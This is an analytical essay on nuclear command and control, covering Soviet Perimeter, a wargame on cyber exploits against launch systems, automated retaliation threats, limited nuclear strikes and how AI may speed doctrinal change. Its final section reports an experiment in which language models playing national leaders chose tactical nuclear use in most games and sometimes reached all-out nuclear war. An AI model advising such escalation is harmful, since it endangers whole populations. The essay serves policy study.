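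Perimeter protected the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate if its leaders were killed or ordinary communications failed. It may also have reduced the pressure to launch on warning, because a leader who trusted it could wait for proof of an attack and still expect retaliation. Because the system required several conditions to be met at once, a single fault, such as a broken seismic sensor or a cut cable, could not have transferred launch authority.

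Those conditions are less independent in a war. An enemy's deliberate attack on communications during a conventional campaign would meet one of them, and a false reading or a single nuclear explosion of uncertain origin could then meet the rest. The officer in the bunker would have to judge the situation without being able to consult a superior. A modern version of the system that used machine learning to interpret sensor data might recognise false readings better, but its operators could struggle to work out why it had reached a conclusion.

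### A wargame with compromised command systems

*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, reports a wargame that explored how people would react to news that an enemy can block their launch orders, which calculation cannot show. The 580 players, in 115 teams, included military officers, officials, academics, business people and students. They played at sites such as the US Naval War College and Stanford University, and in countries such as Norway, Thailand and Argentina.

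Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed country. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirred up a revolt in a disputed region and said it would defend the region by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them pre-emptively. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from sixteen kinds of action, and the players then explained their reasons in surveys.

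The researchers randomly divided the teams into four groups. The first had a cyber "exploit", a way into the enemy's nuclear command system that would probably block its launches for an unknown length of time. The second learned from intelligence reports that the enemy had the same kind of exploit against them. The third had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and the fourth had neither.

| | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
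|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear alert, first scenario** | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| **Nuclear use, first scenario** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Cyberattack with the exploit, second scenario** | 82% | 92% | No exploit | No exploit |
| **Nuclear use, second scenario** | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

None of the teams with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, though they should have been the quickest to do so if fear of losing control led to pre-emption. In the second scenario, they were also the least likely to put nuclear forces on alert. About 60 per cent of their players in the first scenario, and 48 per cent in the second, said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear use. Some doubted their weapons would work at all.

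The teams with an exploit were bolder. Of the 43 teams that described a campaign against enemy nuclear forces in their second plan, 39 included a cyberattack on nuclear command, and about half of those combined it with other attacks on the weapons. Many players thought a cyberattack was less likely to escalate the crisis because it was covert. The idea appealed so much that just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Although the two handouts were worded almost identically, players tended to trust their own exploit more than they feared the enemy's.

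Being vulnerable did not always deter a team from attacking. In the first scenario, teams with both the exploit and the vulnerability used their exploit about half as often as teams with the exploit alone. In the second, they used it slightly more often, and some explained that they had to block the enemy's launches because their own command might fail. This reasoning resembles reciprocal fear, although most of these teams chose a cyberattack rather than a nuclear one.

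Many vulnerable teams also planned more dangerous protections, either delegating launch authority or automating retaliation, and some meant to announce these measures as a deterrent. One team with both the exploit and the vulnerability told lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under that order, a cyberattack that killed nobody could start a nuclear war, and so could a network fault that a technician mistook for an attack.

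The game probably understates some pressures on a weak state. The two countries had equal forces, including nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air, so no team risked losing a small arsenal in a single strike. Each team also played without a live opponent, and nothing it did in the first scenario affected the second, so fear could not build from move to move. But the researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon far more powerful than a real one is likely to be, and even that did not lead vulnerable teams to launch a nuclear first strike.

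If the groups were about the same size, chance could easily explain the difference between 21 per cent (roughly six teams) and 11 per cent (roughly three). The contrast between teams with and without an exploit is more convincing. Seventy-one per cent of the players were American, and only 16 per cent identified themselves as nuclear experts. A three-hour exercise also cannot reproduce the fear of real missiles, and that fear might make leaders more cautious or more desperate.

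The game and the pre-emption rule together suggest that, in an unequal pair, the state that thinks it has the advantage is the more dangerous one. The weaker state is most likely to add to the danger by changing its own command arrangements in a way that makes an accident or a misunderstanding more likely.

### Who takes risks with AI

Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that the states least confident in their ability to retaliate are the most likely to use AI dangerously in nuclear systems. A government that expects to lose its weapons or leaders within minutes may think a faster but less reliable warning program is worth the risk, whereas one that is sure of its second strike gains little from the program and could lose a great deal if it failed.

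The thesis predicts that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, will find automation more tempting than the United States will. Horowitz also points to Russia, where President Vladimir Putin in 2018 described plans for an uncrewed underwater vehicle carrying a large nuclear weapon, and where sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. The United States decided to keep a crew aboard its new B-21 bomber. An uncrewed vehicle that can stay at sea for years might survive a first strike, but it would have no crew to notice if something went wrong.

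If AI lets one side fight a conventional war much faster, the other may fear losing its capital or command posts before its leaders can make a considered decision. Horowitz thinks this fear could encourage launch on warning and pre-delegation, even in a state that keeps AI out of its nuclear forces. A country with plenty of warheads could have the same fear if its army is slower.

Horowitz's examples also fit other explanations. Russia has a large nuclear arsenal, and he attributes its interest in uncrewed weapons to conventional inferiority, which makes it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Russia and North Korea are also autocracies, and he suggests separately that autocrats may favour automation because they distrust their soldiers and want fewer people between themselves and a launch. Comparing Russia with the United States cannot separate these motives. A better test would compare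 autocracies with more and less secure arsenals, or follow one state as its arsenal became more secure.

An insecure state also has good reasons to refuse automation. Horowitz notes that militaries want weapons that work, and leaders want to keep control of escalation. A ruler afraid of decapitation may be just as afraid that a hacker or a faulty program will start a war. A state that lacks confidence in its ability to retaliate may instead buy submarines, bury cables or train more warning officers, if it has the money and time. Horowitz says his thesis must be tested against future evidence, because militaries have only begun to put AI into their nuclear systems.

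A state with a large arsenal can also feel vulnerable if it fears having too little time to decide how to respond to an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz cite two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States might need its own AI-based automatic response system because hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones were shortening the time available.

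### Automated threats as a means of coercion

A state that automates retaliation to protect itself may also be able to use the system to threaten others. Nuclear threats against a nuclear-armed country are often hard to believe because carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation. Handing the decision to a machine can make such threats more believable because it leaves the leader less freedom to back down. Schelling compared such commitments to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car, so the other has to swerve.

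Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on more than 100 current British members of parliament (MPs) and more than 1,000 members of the public. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the scenario participants read, in which Russia invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. In some versions, people would decide whether to launch, while in others a computer would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO intervention. *Out of the Loop* describes a further version that contained only an ambiguous threat.

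Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons if the system was automated. MPs were nine points more likely to support backing down. Explicit threats of either kind were more believable and more effective than the ambiguous one.

The automated threat made MPs more willing to give in, but on average they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates because nobody can reason with a computer, and that this uncertainty made them more cautious. The nine-point difference could also be due to chance, since it amounts to only four or five people in a group of fifty.

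Automation also had drawbacks for the country making the threat. The British public saw Russia as more dangerous after an automated threat than after an ambiguous one, and became more willing to spend on defence and less willing to give up nuclear weapons. The public, but not MPs, thought automation made an accidental launch more likely. That belief could make a threat more frightening, or persuade the target that it must disable the system before an accident happens.

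The participants also had no reason to doubt that the system existed, because the scenario said it did. A real government would have to convince its rival, and it could hardly publish the code without showing the rival how to attack the system. The government might prefer to bluff about having such a system, which would bring some of the coercive benefit without the risk of a faulty launch. The rival's intelligence service would then have to decide whether the claim of automatic retaliation was true, with no safe way to test it.

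## Limited nuclear strikes when command is at risk

A government can also make a nuclear threat more believable by carrying out a small part of it early in a war, hoping its opponent will stop fighting. Even a much weaker state could try this, because it would not have to destroy the opponent's arsenal.

### Reasons to fire early

Suppose a nuclear-armed state is losing a conventional war while enemy bombing and cyberattacks wear down its command system. Its leaders may lose the ability to order a limited strike. If each day of fighting brings a 20 per cent chance of losing that ability, they have about an even chance of still having it after three days, and about one chance in five after a week. A leader who would have preferred to give diplomacy a week may feel forced to decide whether to strike on the second day.

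Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky (2022) describe this pressure in *Nuclear decisionmaking, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies*, a study for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They add that the same damage could instead discourage a limited strike, because a leader who no longer trusts the links to the forces may doubt that the strike would go as ordered.

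The strike would also signal resolve, at a point when weaker signals may have failed. Nuclear alerts are a poor way to send a message. Durkalec and colleagues note that during the Cuban missile crisis, the general American mobilisation around the Caribbean seems to have impressed Soviet leaders more than the large nuclear alert did. Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, writes that in 1973 American officials ordered an alert purely as a diplomatic signal and thought they could keep it from the public, which was impossible. The enemy would certainly notice a nuclear explosion, but would still have to work out whether it was a demand to stop or the first of several strikes.

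An early strike might halt the campaign that threatens command. A few weapons could destroy some of the bases the campaign depends on, but they could not stop hackers working from another continent, so the strike would have to work mainly by frightening enemy leaders into calling off the attacks. This is most plausible if those leaders never meant to endanger nuclear command, for instance because they were attacking satellites that also served conventional forces. A private warning could alert them to the danger at far less risk, though they might dismiss it as a bluff.

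This matters only to a government that thinks nuclear use might help it. In the *Hacking Nuclear Stability* wargame, teams with only a vulnerability never thought it might. But their forces matched the enemy's, so they had less reason for desperation than a state facing a much stronger enemy.

### The American search for smaller options

A stronger state has reason to want limited nuclear options because its threat of a massive attack over a regional stake is hard to believe when the other side could reply in kind. This reason has little to do with fear for its own command.

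James Schlesinger, the US defence secretary, made this argument publicly in his annual report for 1974. In *Strategic Forces*, Schlesinger (1974) conceded that Americans themselves found it hard to believe they would destroy Soviet cities in response to a limited attack on military targets that killed relatively few civilians. An opponent might therefore be willing to test them. He wanted the president to have options other than "suicide or surrender".

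The existing plans offered few limited options. According to the *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, written by officials whom the White House had told to review nuclear policy, the smallest option in the main war plan used 2,500 warheads. Regional commanders had plans for using fewer weapons, but no national policy guided those plans. The procedures for releasing those weapons were slow, and senior officials had not practised them. There had also been no presidential guidance on how to plan for a nuclear conflict, according to a White House memorandum in the State Department's document collection, *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

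President Nixon supplied that guidance in January 1974 in a directive called NSDM-242. If deterrence failed, planners were to seek an end to the war on acceptable terms at the lowest feasible level of conflict, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *NSDM 242*. The working group had proposed four classes of attack, from massive to small and regional. A limited attack would deny the enemy a local objective while threatening, but not harming, the targets its leaders valued most. This was meant to give those leaders time to reconsider and leave them with something to lose.

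The NSSM 169 Working Group wanted limited attacks to spare the enemy's national command, communications and surveillance. Enemy leaders would need these to see that the attack was limited, restrain their own forces and negotiate. But if escalation got out of control, the United States would target the enemy regime and its means of control. A Soviet leader who knew of this plan could have taken an attack on Soviet command, even jamming to support a conventional battle, as a sign that the limited phase was over.

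Some officials doubted from the start that anyone could use a few nuclear weapons without setting off a much larger war, according to the History News Network. Schlesinger replied to such critics that carefully prepared options would discourage nuclear war. The working group was more guarded. It assumed both sides had limits to the losses they would accept, and admitted the concept might fail against an enemy that would accept any loss or had no means of pausing to reconsider.

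Later presidents kept the idea of limited nuclear strikes and demanded more of the command system. Hays (2026) traces this in *On the Precipice* through President Carter's 1980 directive PD-59, which called for flexible targeting and lasting command links, and a further directive under President Reagan. In 1981 the Reagan administration announced a five-year, $18 billion programme to strengthen command so that the United States could fight a graduated nuclear war. The weapons changed less. Colby argues in *The Need for Limited Nuclear Options* that American forces after the Cold War were still designed mainly to deliver one devastating blow.

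The more recent debate is about a supposed Russian doctrine that Western analysts call "escalate to de-escalate", in which Russia would use a few nuclear weapons to end a conventional war on good terms before losing it. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) calls the doctrine "purported", and Hays says only that Russia's repeated nuclear threats may indicate a growing interest in limited use. Such threats are hard to interpret because a government can benefit from them without intending to carry them out.

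The idea also exists outside Russia. Durkalec and colleagues point to a French concept of a nuclear "warning shot", and the American working group wanted commanders to be ready to use nuclear weapons first, possibly in the early phases of a conventional war. In most of these cases, the stated reason for early use is that a state is losing a battle, so a threat to command would be an additional reason.

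### Keeping a nuclear war limited

Limiting a nuclear war demands far more of a command system than massive retaliation does. The Australian strategist Desmond Ball based his 1981 paper "Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?" on this difference. Lin (1983), a condensation of Ball's paper under the same title, explains that massive retaliation needs only a small number of surviving weapons and a way to send one order. Anything beyond that is backup. In a controlled war, leaders must hit particular targets at particular times, follow a fast-changing situation and keep two-way contact with their own commanders and with the enemy. Every part of the command system is then necessary for some option, which leaves little backup.

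A simplified calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a retaliation order can travel over any of five independent links, while limiting the war requires all five of these separate tasks: seeing what the enemy has done, reaching the chosen unit, learning the result, talking to the enemy, and ordering one's own forces to stop.

| Chance that each link or task works | Retaliation order gets through | One side can do all five tasks | Both sides can do all five tasks |
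|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | Over 99.9% | 59% | 35% |
| **70%** | 99.8% | 17% | 3% |
| **50%** | 97% | 3% | 0.1% |

Damage to command systems that barely affects a government's ability to retaliate can ruin its chance of controlling a nuclear war. The calculation is too strict in one respect, because two governments that know very little about the state of a war might still stop it by ceasing fire. But each would have to trust that the other had ceased fire too.

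Ball stressed that both sides would have to cooperate to keep a nuclear war limited, and he saw no interest in doing so in Soviet military doctrine, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Strategist calls limited nuclear war 'nonsense'*. Even if both governments had wanted to limit a war, they might have been unable to communicate. The American terminals of the hotline to Moscow were in command centres that the Soviet Union was likely to target, so an attack on Washington would have cut the line when it was most needed, as Lin notes.

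Ball estimated that the Soviet Union could leave the American command system unable to manage a coordinated and measured response by using 2 per cent of its warheads. Steinbruner, of the Brookings Institution, estimated that either superpower could incapacitate the other's command with 1 to 5 per cent of its arsenal, and thought 1 per cent was probably enough. According to the press report *Doubts about nuclear war abilities*, the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London judged in 1980 that leaders would probably lack the information for full control once an exchange passed 50 to 100 detonations.

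One per cent of a 10,000-warhead arsenal is 100 warheads. An attack of that size could be a limited strike on military bases or an attempt at decapitation, and the defender could not tell which from the number of warheads alone. Leaders would have to judge from the targets, using sensors that the attack might already have damaged.

Steinbruner also describes how people in the command system change their behaviour as a crisis deepens, shifting from negative controls, which prevent unauthorised launches, towards positive controls, which ensure that authorised launches are carried out. Commanders make part of this shift on their own, in response to local conditions, so central leaders cannot know its full effects in advance. A government attempting a carefully limited strike would therefore be acting just as its forces became harder to restrain.

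These estimates are about forty years old and mostly concern deliberate attacks on command. There was also some incentive to sound alarming. Carter (1985) observed in *Scientific American* that officials had begun to discuss the problem openly because they thought it would never get attention otherwise, and that analysts had then described it in "lurid detail". Ball did not think that a few nuclear explosions would bring down the whole American system, and his prediction of all-out war applied to exchanges between the two superpowers' strategic forces, not to a war confined to Europe. His argument is therefore weak against the possibility of a single small strike in a regional war, but much stronger against plans for a long series of measured exchanges.

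Some of Ball's technical reasons still hold. Low-frequency radio needs large antennas that are hard to protect, and airborne command posts eventually have to land. In Ball's scenario, command breaks down largely because of nuclear attacks, but AI-assisted cyberattacks and jamming could degrade it before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. A government would then be most tempted to try limited nuclear use after losing some of the means to keep the war limited.

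Ball expected leaders who understood all this to avoid any nuclear strikes, even selective ones. If war came anyway, he expected pressure to launch an all-out attack while command still worked. American governments kept planning limited strikes despite such warnings. Doubts about control therefore do not reliably prevent planning, but they might still make a president refuse to carry out the plan.

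### Reasons to fire more than a few

Much of the pressure a limited strike puts on an enemy comes from the weapons held back, which the enemy risks facing if it fights on. A state that fears losing those weapons to a disarming strike might therefore plan a larger early attack instead.

Suppose a state has 60 weapons and fires two. If its enemy could destroy only 10 per cent of the remaining 58, and orders would reach 90 per cent of the surviving weapons, the state can still threaten the enemy with about 47. If the enemy could destroy 90 per cent and orders would reach only half of the surviving weapons, it can threaten the enemy with about three. In the second case, firing two weapons puts the enemy on full alert, may provoke the disarming strike the state feared, and leaves most of the arsenal on the ground, exposed to that strike. Steinbruner thought a threat to command gave a superpower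 a powerful incentive to start a war it believed it could no longer avoid.

Missile defence could also rule out a very small strike. Durkalec and colleagues suggest that an attacker facing dense defences might have to choose between backing down and firing many more weapons. According to a 1974 memorandum described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option?*, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought many of the proposed American options for limited strikes were too timid. In his view, a mild strike would probably convince the enemy to persevere, reply in kind, or both.

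A larger attack would rarely save the weaker state. Unless it destroyed a good part of the enemy's arsenal, the enemy could reply with overwhelming force and would have less reason to spare cities. The working group saw a similar danger in attacks that went beyond what was needed to check the enemy, since they could give the enemy more reason to prolong and widen the war.

The size of the strike a threatened state plans probably depends on whether its leaders think they can still stop the war. If they do, a small strike leaves them with weapons to bargain with. If they are sure that a disarming attack is coming, they see little reason to hold back weapons they expect to lose. Failing communications make this judgement harder, because leaders may not know whether an outage is a side effect of the conventional war or the start of a disarming attack.

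### A regional war, decision by decision

Durkalec and colleagues follow a national leader through a regional war between nuclear-armed rivals, assuming the technology they expected between 2025 and 2030. At each decision, they consider what the leader knows, how much time the leader has to deliberate and whether orders will reach the forces. They then ask how new technology changes the benefits, risks and feasibility of each choice. The study is a structured argument rather than an experiment, and they found a counter-hypothesis to every hypothesis about these technologies. It is most useful for showing that the same damage to command can matter in different ways as a war goes on.

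Suppose a state is losing ground in a war, one of its satellite feeds has failed and a command post has stopped answering. Its leaders have a reason to cross the nuclear threshold now if they think the enemy is cutting their links before a disarming strike, but they have a reason to wait if they suspect that a limited strike order would arrive late or garbled.

Better data could make leaders more or less cautious. It might show that the battlefield is less desperate than they feared. But planning software with accurate, current data might also show them how a few nuclear weapons could stop an offensive while killing fewer civilians, and so make nuclear use easier to accept. Leaders may trust such advice too much because they don't understand how the software produced it.

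Durkalec and colleagues list four possible replies for the leader of the attacked side: a proportionate nuclear strike, a much larger one, a non-nuclear response, or carrying on with the existing campaign. Carrying on could appeal to a side that is close to winning, since it would show that nuclear use had gained the enemy nothing. But failing to answer with nuclear weapons might encourage the attacker to use them again.

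Unreliable data makes larger nuclear responses more likely in at least two ways. Leaders who cannot tell how many missiles are coming, or where they are headed, may launch before the missiles land. And if they no longer trust the command system to carry out a small, precise strike, a disproportionate one may be the only nuclear option left.

They also have to consider how much the *enemy* can still see. If the enemy has lost most of its warning sensors, it could mistake even conventional long-range missiles for part of a disarming attack. A side that disabled those sensors earlier to gain an advantage in the conventional war might now badly want the enemy to see clearly. It could explain its intentions over a direct line, but the enemy might not believe it.

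Blair and colleagues also warn that a US president who responds with a limited strike but fears losing contact with military commanders may authorise further strikes in advance. Commanders would then have the means to widen the war while the president was trying to contain it, and withdrawing those means would take time. Blair and colleagues doubt that any command system can be flexible enough for a limited nuclear war and still rule out unauthorised launches. They recommend relying less on limited options.

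If both sides have used nuclear weapons and neither gives in, one may consider expanding its attacks, perhaps by firing dozens of weapons into the other's homeland. By this stage, nuclear explosions may have added to the earlier damage from jamming and cyberattacks. Leaders may not know which of their own forces have survived or how badly they have hurt the enemy. If the enemy falls silent, they may not be able to tell whether it has decided to stop or has lost contact with its own forces.

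Durkalec and colleagues think that leaders in this position could neither make an informed decision nor be confident that their forces would carry it out. That might discourage them from expanding the war, but it could also make the defender more dangerous. The attacker may first disable the defender's warning systems and command posts to get a limited strike through, and a panicking defender could then mistake the strike for attempted decapitation.

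By the time command is at risk, a leader may have few non-nuclear options left. Many cyber weapons work only once, and the fighting will have destroyed satellites, aircraft and other equipment. To still have a powerful non-nuclear option, the leader would have had to save one from the start of the war. The leader's trust in AI advice would depend on how good that advice had been earlier on.

The last decision is whether to launch an all-out attack. A desperate leader whose enemy has a small arsenal might accept high error rates in the systems that locate enemy weapons, since destroying only some of them would still reduce the damage. Working sensors could make such an attack more likely by locating those weapons, or prevent it by showing how many would survive.

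## How AI adoption could speed doctrinal change

A leader with only minutes to decide will mostly depend on orders and options that planners wrote years earlier. Governments have usually been slow to rewrite them. In 1968, Strategic Air Command's history suggested firing on warning of an attack, but the idea took a decade or more to reach the war plan. AI could shorten such delays by cutting the time leaders have to deliberate, making governments afraid of falling behind, encouraging worst-case estimates and giving planners more strike options.

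### Standing orders instead of deliberation

On Blair's timeline, everything except the president's deliberation takes about 23 of the 30 minutes between launch and impact. If an attack arrived in 20 minutes and the other steps still took about 23, the president would have no time to deliberate. The government would have to decide beforehand whether to launch before impact, through standing orders such as launch on warning or pre-delegation, or accept riding out the attack.

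*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, warns that hypersonic gliders could cut a decision window of 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten, because AI-assisted navigation helps them manoeuvre around sensors and defences. That is probably too pessimistic for the United States, whose infrared satellites should still detect the rocket that launches a glider. Officers would know about the launch but not where the glider was heading. A state with radars but no warning satellites would lose far more time.

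Even small time savings are valuable. If AI took three minutes off detection and reporting, the president would have ten minutes to think instead of seven. Horowitz expects the extra time to encourage careful reasoning over snap judgement. But a government could also use it to make launch on warning more dependable, which would entrench the policy.

Horowitz argues that faster conventional war could also create demand for standing orders. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) cites a report that the Maven targeting system lets an operator approve up to 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. Ford, a former senior American arms-control official, worries that attacking leaders may fail to notice which of their strikes threaten the enemy's nuclear command. But Horowitz points out that nuclear war plans already allow for rapid conventional defeat, so faster wars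 may add less pressure than they seem to.

Standing orders can be better than hurried decisions because planners can debate them for months. AI Frontiers notes that leaders short of time tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that many of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came in its first days. But planners cannot know the situation in which someone will carry out a standing order, such as whether technicians had found an intruder in the warning network the week before.

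### Copying a rival

Governments may fear a rival's lead in AI more than a lead in weapons. AI Frontiers points out that China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads, or 16 per cent of the American total of 3,700. Few leaders would feel safe with 16 per cent of a rival's AI capability, because they fear that whoever gets ahead in AI could stay ahead for good. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, American commentators called it a "Sputnik moment".

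A government also has to guess how far a rival has brought AI into nuclear command, using speeches, procurement notices and progress in civilian AI, and it could easily guess wrong. According to AI Frontiers, a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found no projects on nuclear decisions, though the military might keep its most sensitive work out of such requests. A foreign official might still assume that "intelligentization", a programme the Chinese military has pursued for a decade, extends to nuclear decisions. If the American government started its own nuclear programme of this kind because it wrongly believed China had one, China could then copy it.

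Copying a rival's AI tools changes nuclear doctrine only in some cases. A state can adopt a program that sorts satellite images faster without changing its nuclear policy. It might change that policy if it adopts a warning tool fast enough to support launch on warning, or if its leaders believe the rival can now act before they can meet.

States do not always copy a rival's nuclear automation. Americans have known since at least the 1990s about Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the loss of the leadership, but the United States has not built an equivalent. In a ChinaTalk interview, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, attributed Russia's use of such a system to distrust of its own personnel, and thought the United States had much less need for one because it expects its officers to carry out a valid order. Imitation seems more likely with tools that offer an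 ordinary military advantage. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, said in the same interview that the United States would want to match or beat other countries at using AI to find submarines, even though it would prefer its rivals to have secure second-strike forces.

### Worst-case estimates

Intelligence analysts often give a range of estimates, and military planners have good reason to prepare for the worst one. Over time, the worst estimate can become the one everyone uses. In the 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had gained a large lead in bombers, and then in missiles. Neither lead existed, but AI Frontiers argues that these beliefs still contributed to the Cuban missile crisis.

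Worst-case assumptions also compound. Suppose a disarming strike requires a rival to find the launchers, block the launch orders and intercept any missiles that survive. If analysts' best estimate is an independent 20 per cent chance of success at each task, the rival has less than a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at all three. If planners instead assume a worst case of 50 per cent for each, the chance rises to 12.5 per cent, even though none of the three assumptions looks absurd.

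Estimates of a rival's AI are harder to correct than estimates of its missiles or ships, which analysts can count. Experts dispute what AI benchmarks measure, and nobody knows how well scores on them predict performance in battle. By the time an intelligence agency has assessed one model, the rival may have a better one. Planners could therefore build an inflated estimate into war plans before anyone has evidence against it.

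Before the First World War, many people believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. AI Frontiers argues that this belief hastened the war, though the technology turned out to favour defenders. It describes a similar belief today that AI rewards whoever strikes first.

Governments can respond to inflated threat estimates in different ways. American fears of a window of vulnerability in the late 1970s led mainly to spending on weapons and command systems. A frightened government is more likely to change its doctrine when that is quicker than buying protection. If it already has warning sensors and missiles it can launch quickly, it can adopt launch on warning by issuing new orders, whereas fielding a new class of submarine takes decades.

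### More strike options

Ford thinks AI could give a president better choices than are available now. A president with only a few minutes to decide would get little help in removing some targets from a prepared strike and adding others. A program might work out the military effects and civilian harm of the revised strike in that time. Ford accepts that experienced advisers might do better if they had days to work, but a president facing incoming missiles could not wait that long.

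In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, wants AI to predict how an enemy would react. In a hypothetical example, the United States is considering a conventional attack on a Chinese naval base on Hainan island. The model might estimate a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. A commander planning a limited nuclear strike could also use the model to predict which option was most likely to end the war and which was most likely to bring a full-scale nuclear reply. Peters would treat the answers as one input and leave the decision to people.

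Ford's proposal relies mostly on physics and population data, which engineers can check, whereas Peters's relies on judging the fears and political calculations of a few people in Beijing. Ford doubts that anyone can automate judgements of that kind. The predictions also have almost nothing to be tested against. Distinguishing a true risk of 10 per cent from one of 20 per cent would take roughly 70 comparable crises. Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it predicts enemy reactions better than people do, but nobody can yet show that it does so for nuclear war.

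Writing for the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons, Kimball (2026) warns in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that commanders under pressure may receive menus of options from such tools and overlook more creative solutions. They may also trust a confident answer that is wrong. Ford recognises this danger, citing claims that Israeli officers in Gaza simply approved targets suggested by an AI program called Lavender, though he says he cannot judge whether the claims are fair.

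A longer list of options can also make limited strikes look safer than they are. Suppose every limited strike has a 30 per cent chance of leading to all-out war, and a program's estimates have independent errors of about ten percentage points. If the program assesses four strikes, the lowest estimate will be about 20 per cent on average. If it assesses a hundred, the lowest will be about 5 per cent, and a leader who picks that strike because it looks safest will greatly underestimate the risk. Statisticians can correct for this, provided someone tells the leader how many options the program rejected.

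In the 1970s American officials spent years trying to get nuclear options smaller than the 2,500-warhead attack in the main war plan. AI might draft hundreds of such options in a day. Once an option exists, planners can rehearse it and ask for weapons that suit it, so a government could drift towards limited nuclear use without ever deciding that it was wise. But a limited strike needs trained crews, release procedures and reliable communications, which software cannot supply. Better planning might also reduce reliance on nuclear weapons. Vaddi suggested that a conventional weapon already circling nearby could destroy a mobile launcher that planners would otherwise reserve a nuclear warhead for.

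### Hype, distrust and calibration

The harm these tools do will depend partly on when governments build policy around them. Horowitz argues that trust in a new technology often passes through hype, then distrust, then calibration, when people's expectations match what the technology can do.

During the hype, users overrate the technology and stop looking for its mistakes, a tendency called automation bias. Horowitz cites experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people monitored a task with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse, because they missed events it failed to flag and followed its bad advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003, misplaced confidence in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe led to friendly fire.

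Accidents and disappointments can then make people trust the technology too little, even as it improves. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature. In nuclear warning, officers could make a similar mistake by ignoring a program that had correctly identified a false alarm.

Horowitz considers the hype stage the most dangerous for nuclear stability. Militaries might rely too heavily on algorithms for early warning, or take risks in a crisis because they overrate their own surveillance. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. An officer who had learned to trust the system more might have passed on the warning.

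Doctrine based on inflated expectations of AI can remain in place after those expectations fade. Suppose planners adopt launch on warning because they think new software will produce a serious false alarm only once in 1,000 years, which implies about a 2 per cent chance of one over twenty years. If the true rate is once in 50 years, the chance is 33 per cent. By the time they discover the error, they may have built exercises, alert schedules and procurement around the policy, and a rival may have adopted launch on warning in response.

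Calibration is also likely to take longer in nuclear warning than in most fields, because operators have no real attacks to learn from and a major software update can make their experience outdated. Horowitz thinks training can help. He and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI tended to be overconfident in it. He also concedes that some technologies never go through a hype stage, and that slight distrust may be a useful safeguard in missile warning.

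### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have placed language models in simulated crises, which gives some idea of the advice an overconfident government might receive. In the best-known recent experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games totalling 329 turns. The models acted as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

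Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear strikes in 76 per cent. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that a rule simulating accidents turned into all-out war. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
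|---|---|---|---|
| **Tactical nuclear use or higher** | 64% | 86% | 79% |
| **Threat of strategic strikes or higher** | 36% | 64% | 29% |
| **All-out nuclear war** | 14% | 0% | 7% |

The 95 per cent figure may overstate how often a nuclear weapon went off. Payne's scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above an actual tactical strike, so a game could pass the tactical level without a nuclear explosion.

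The models tended to treat tactical nuclear weapons as a manageable way to apply pressure, but after a model reached the tactical level or higher, its opponent de-escalated in only 4 of 28 cases. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", but the game's accident rule escalated them to all-out war.

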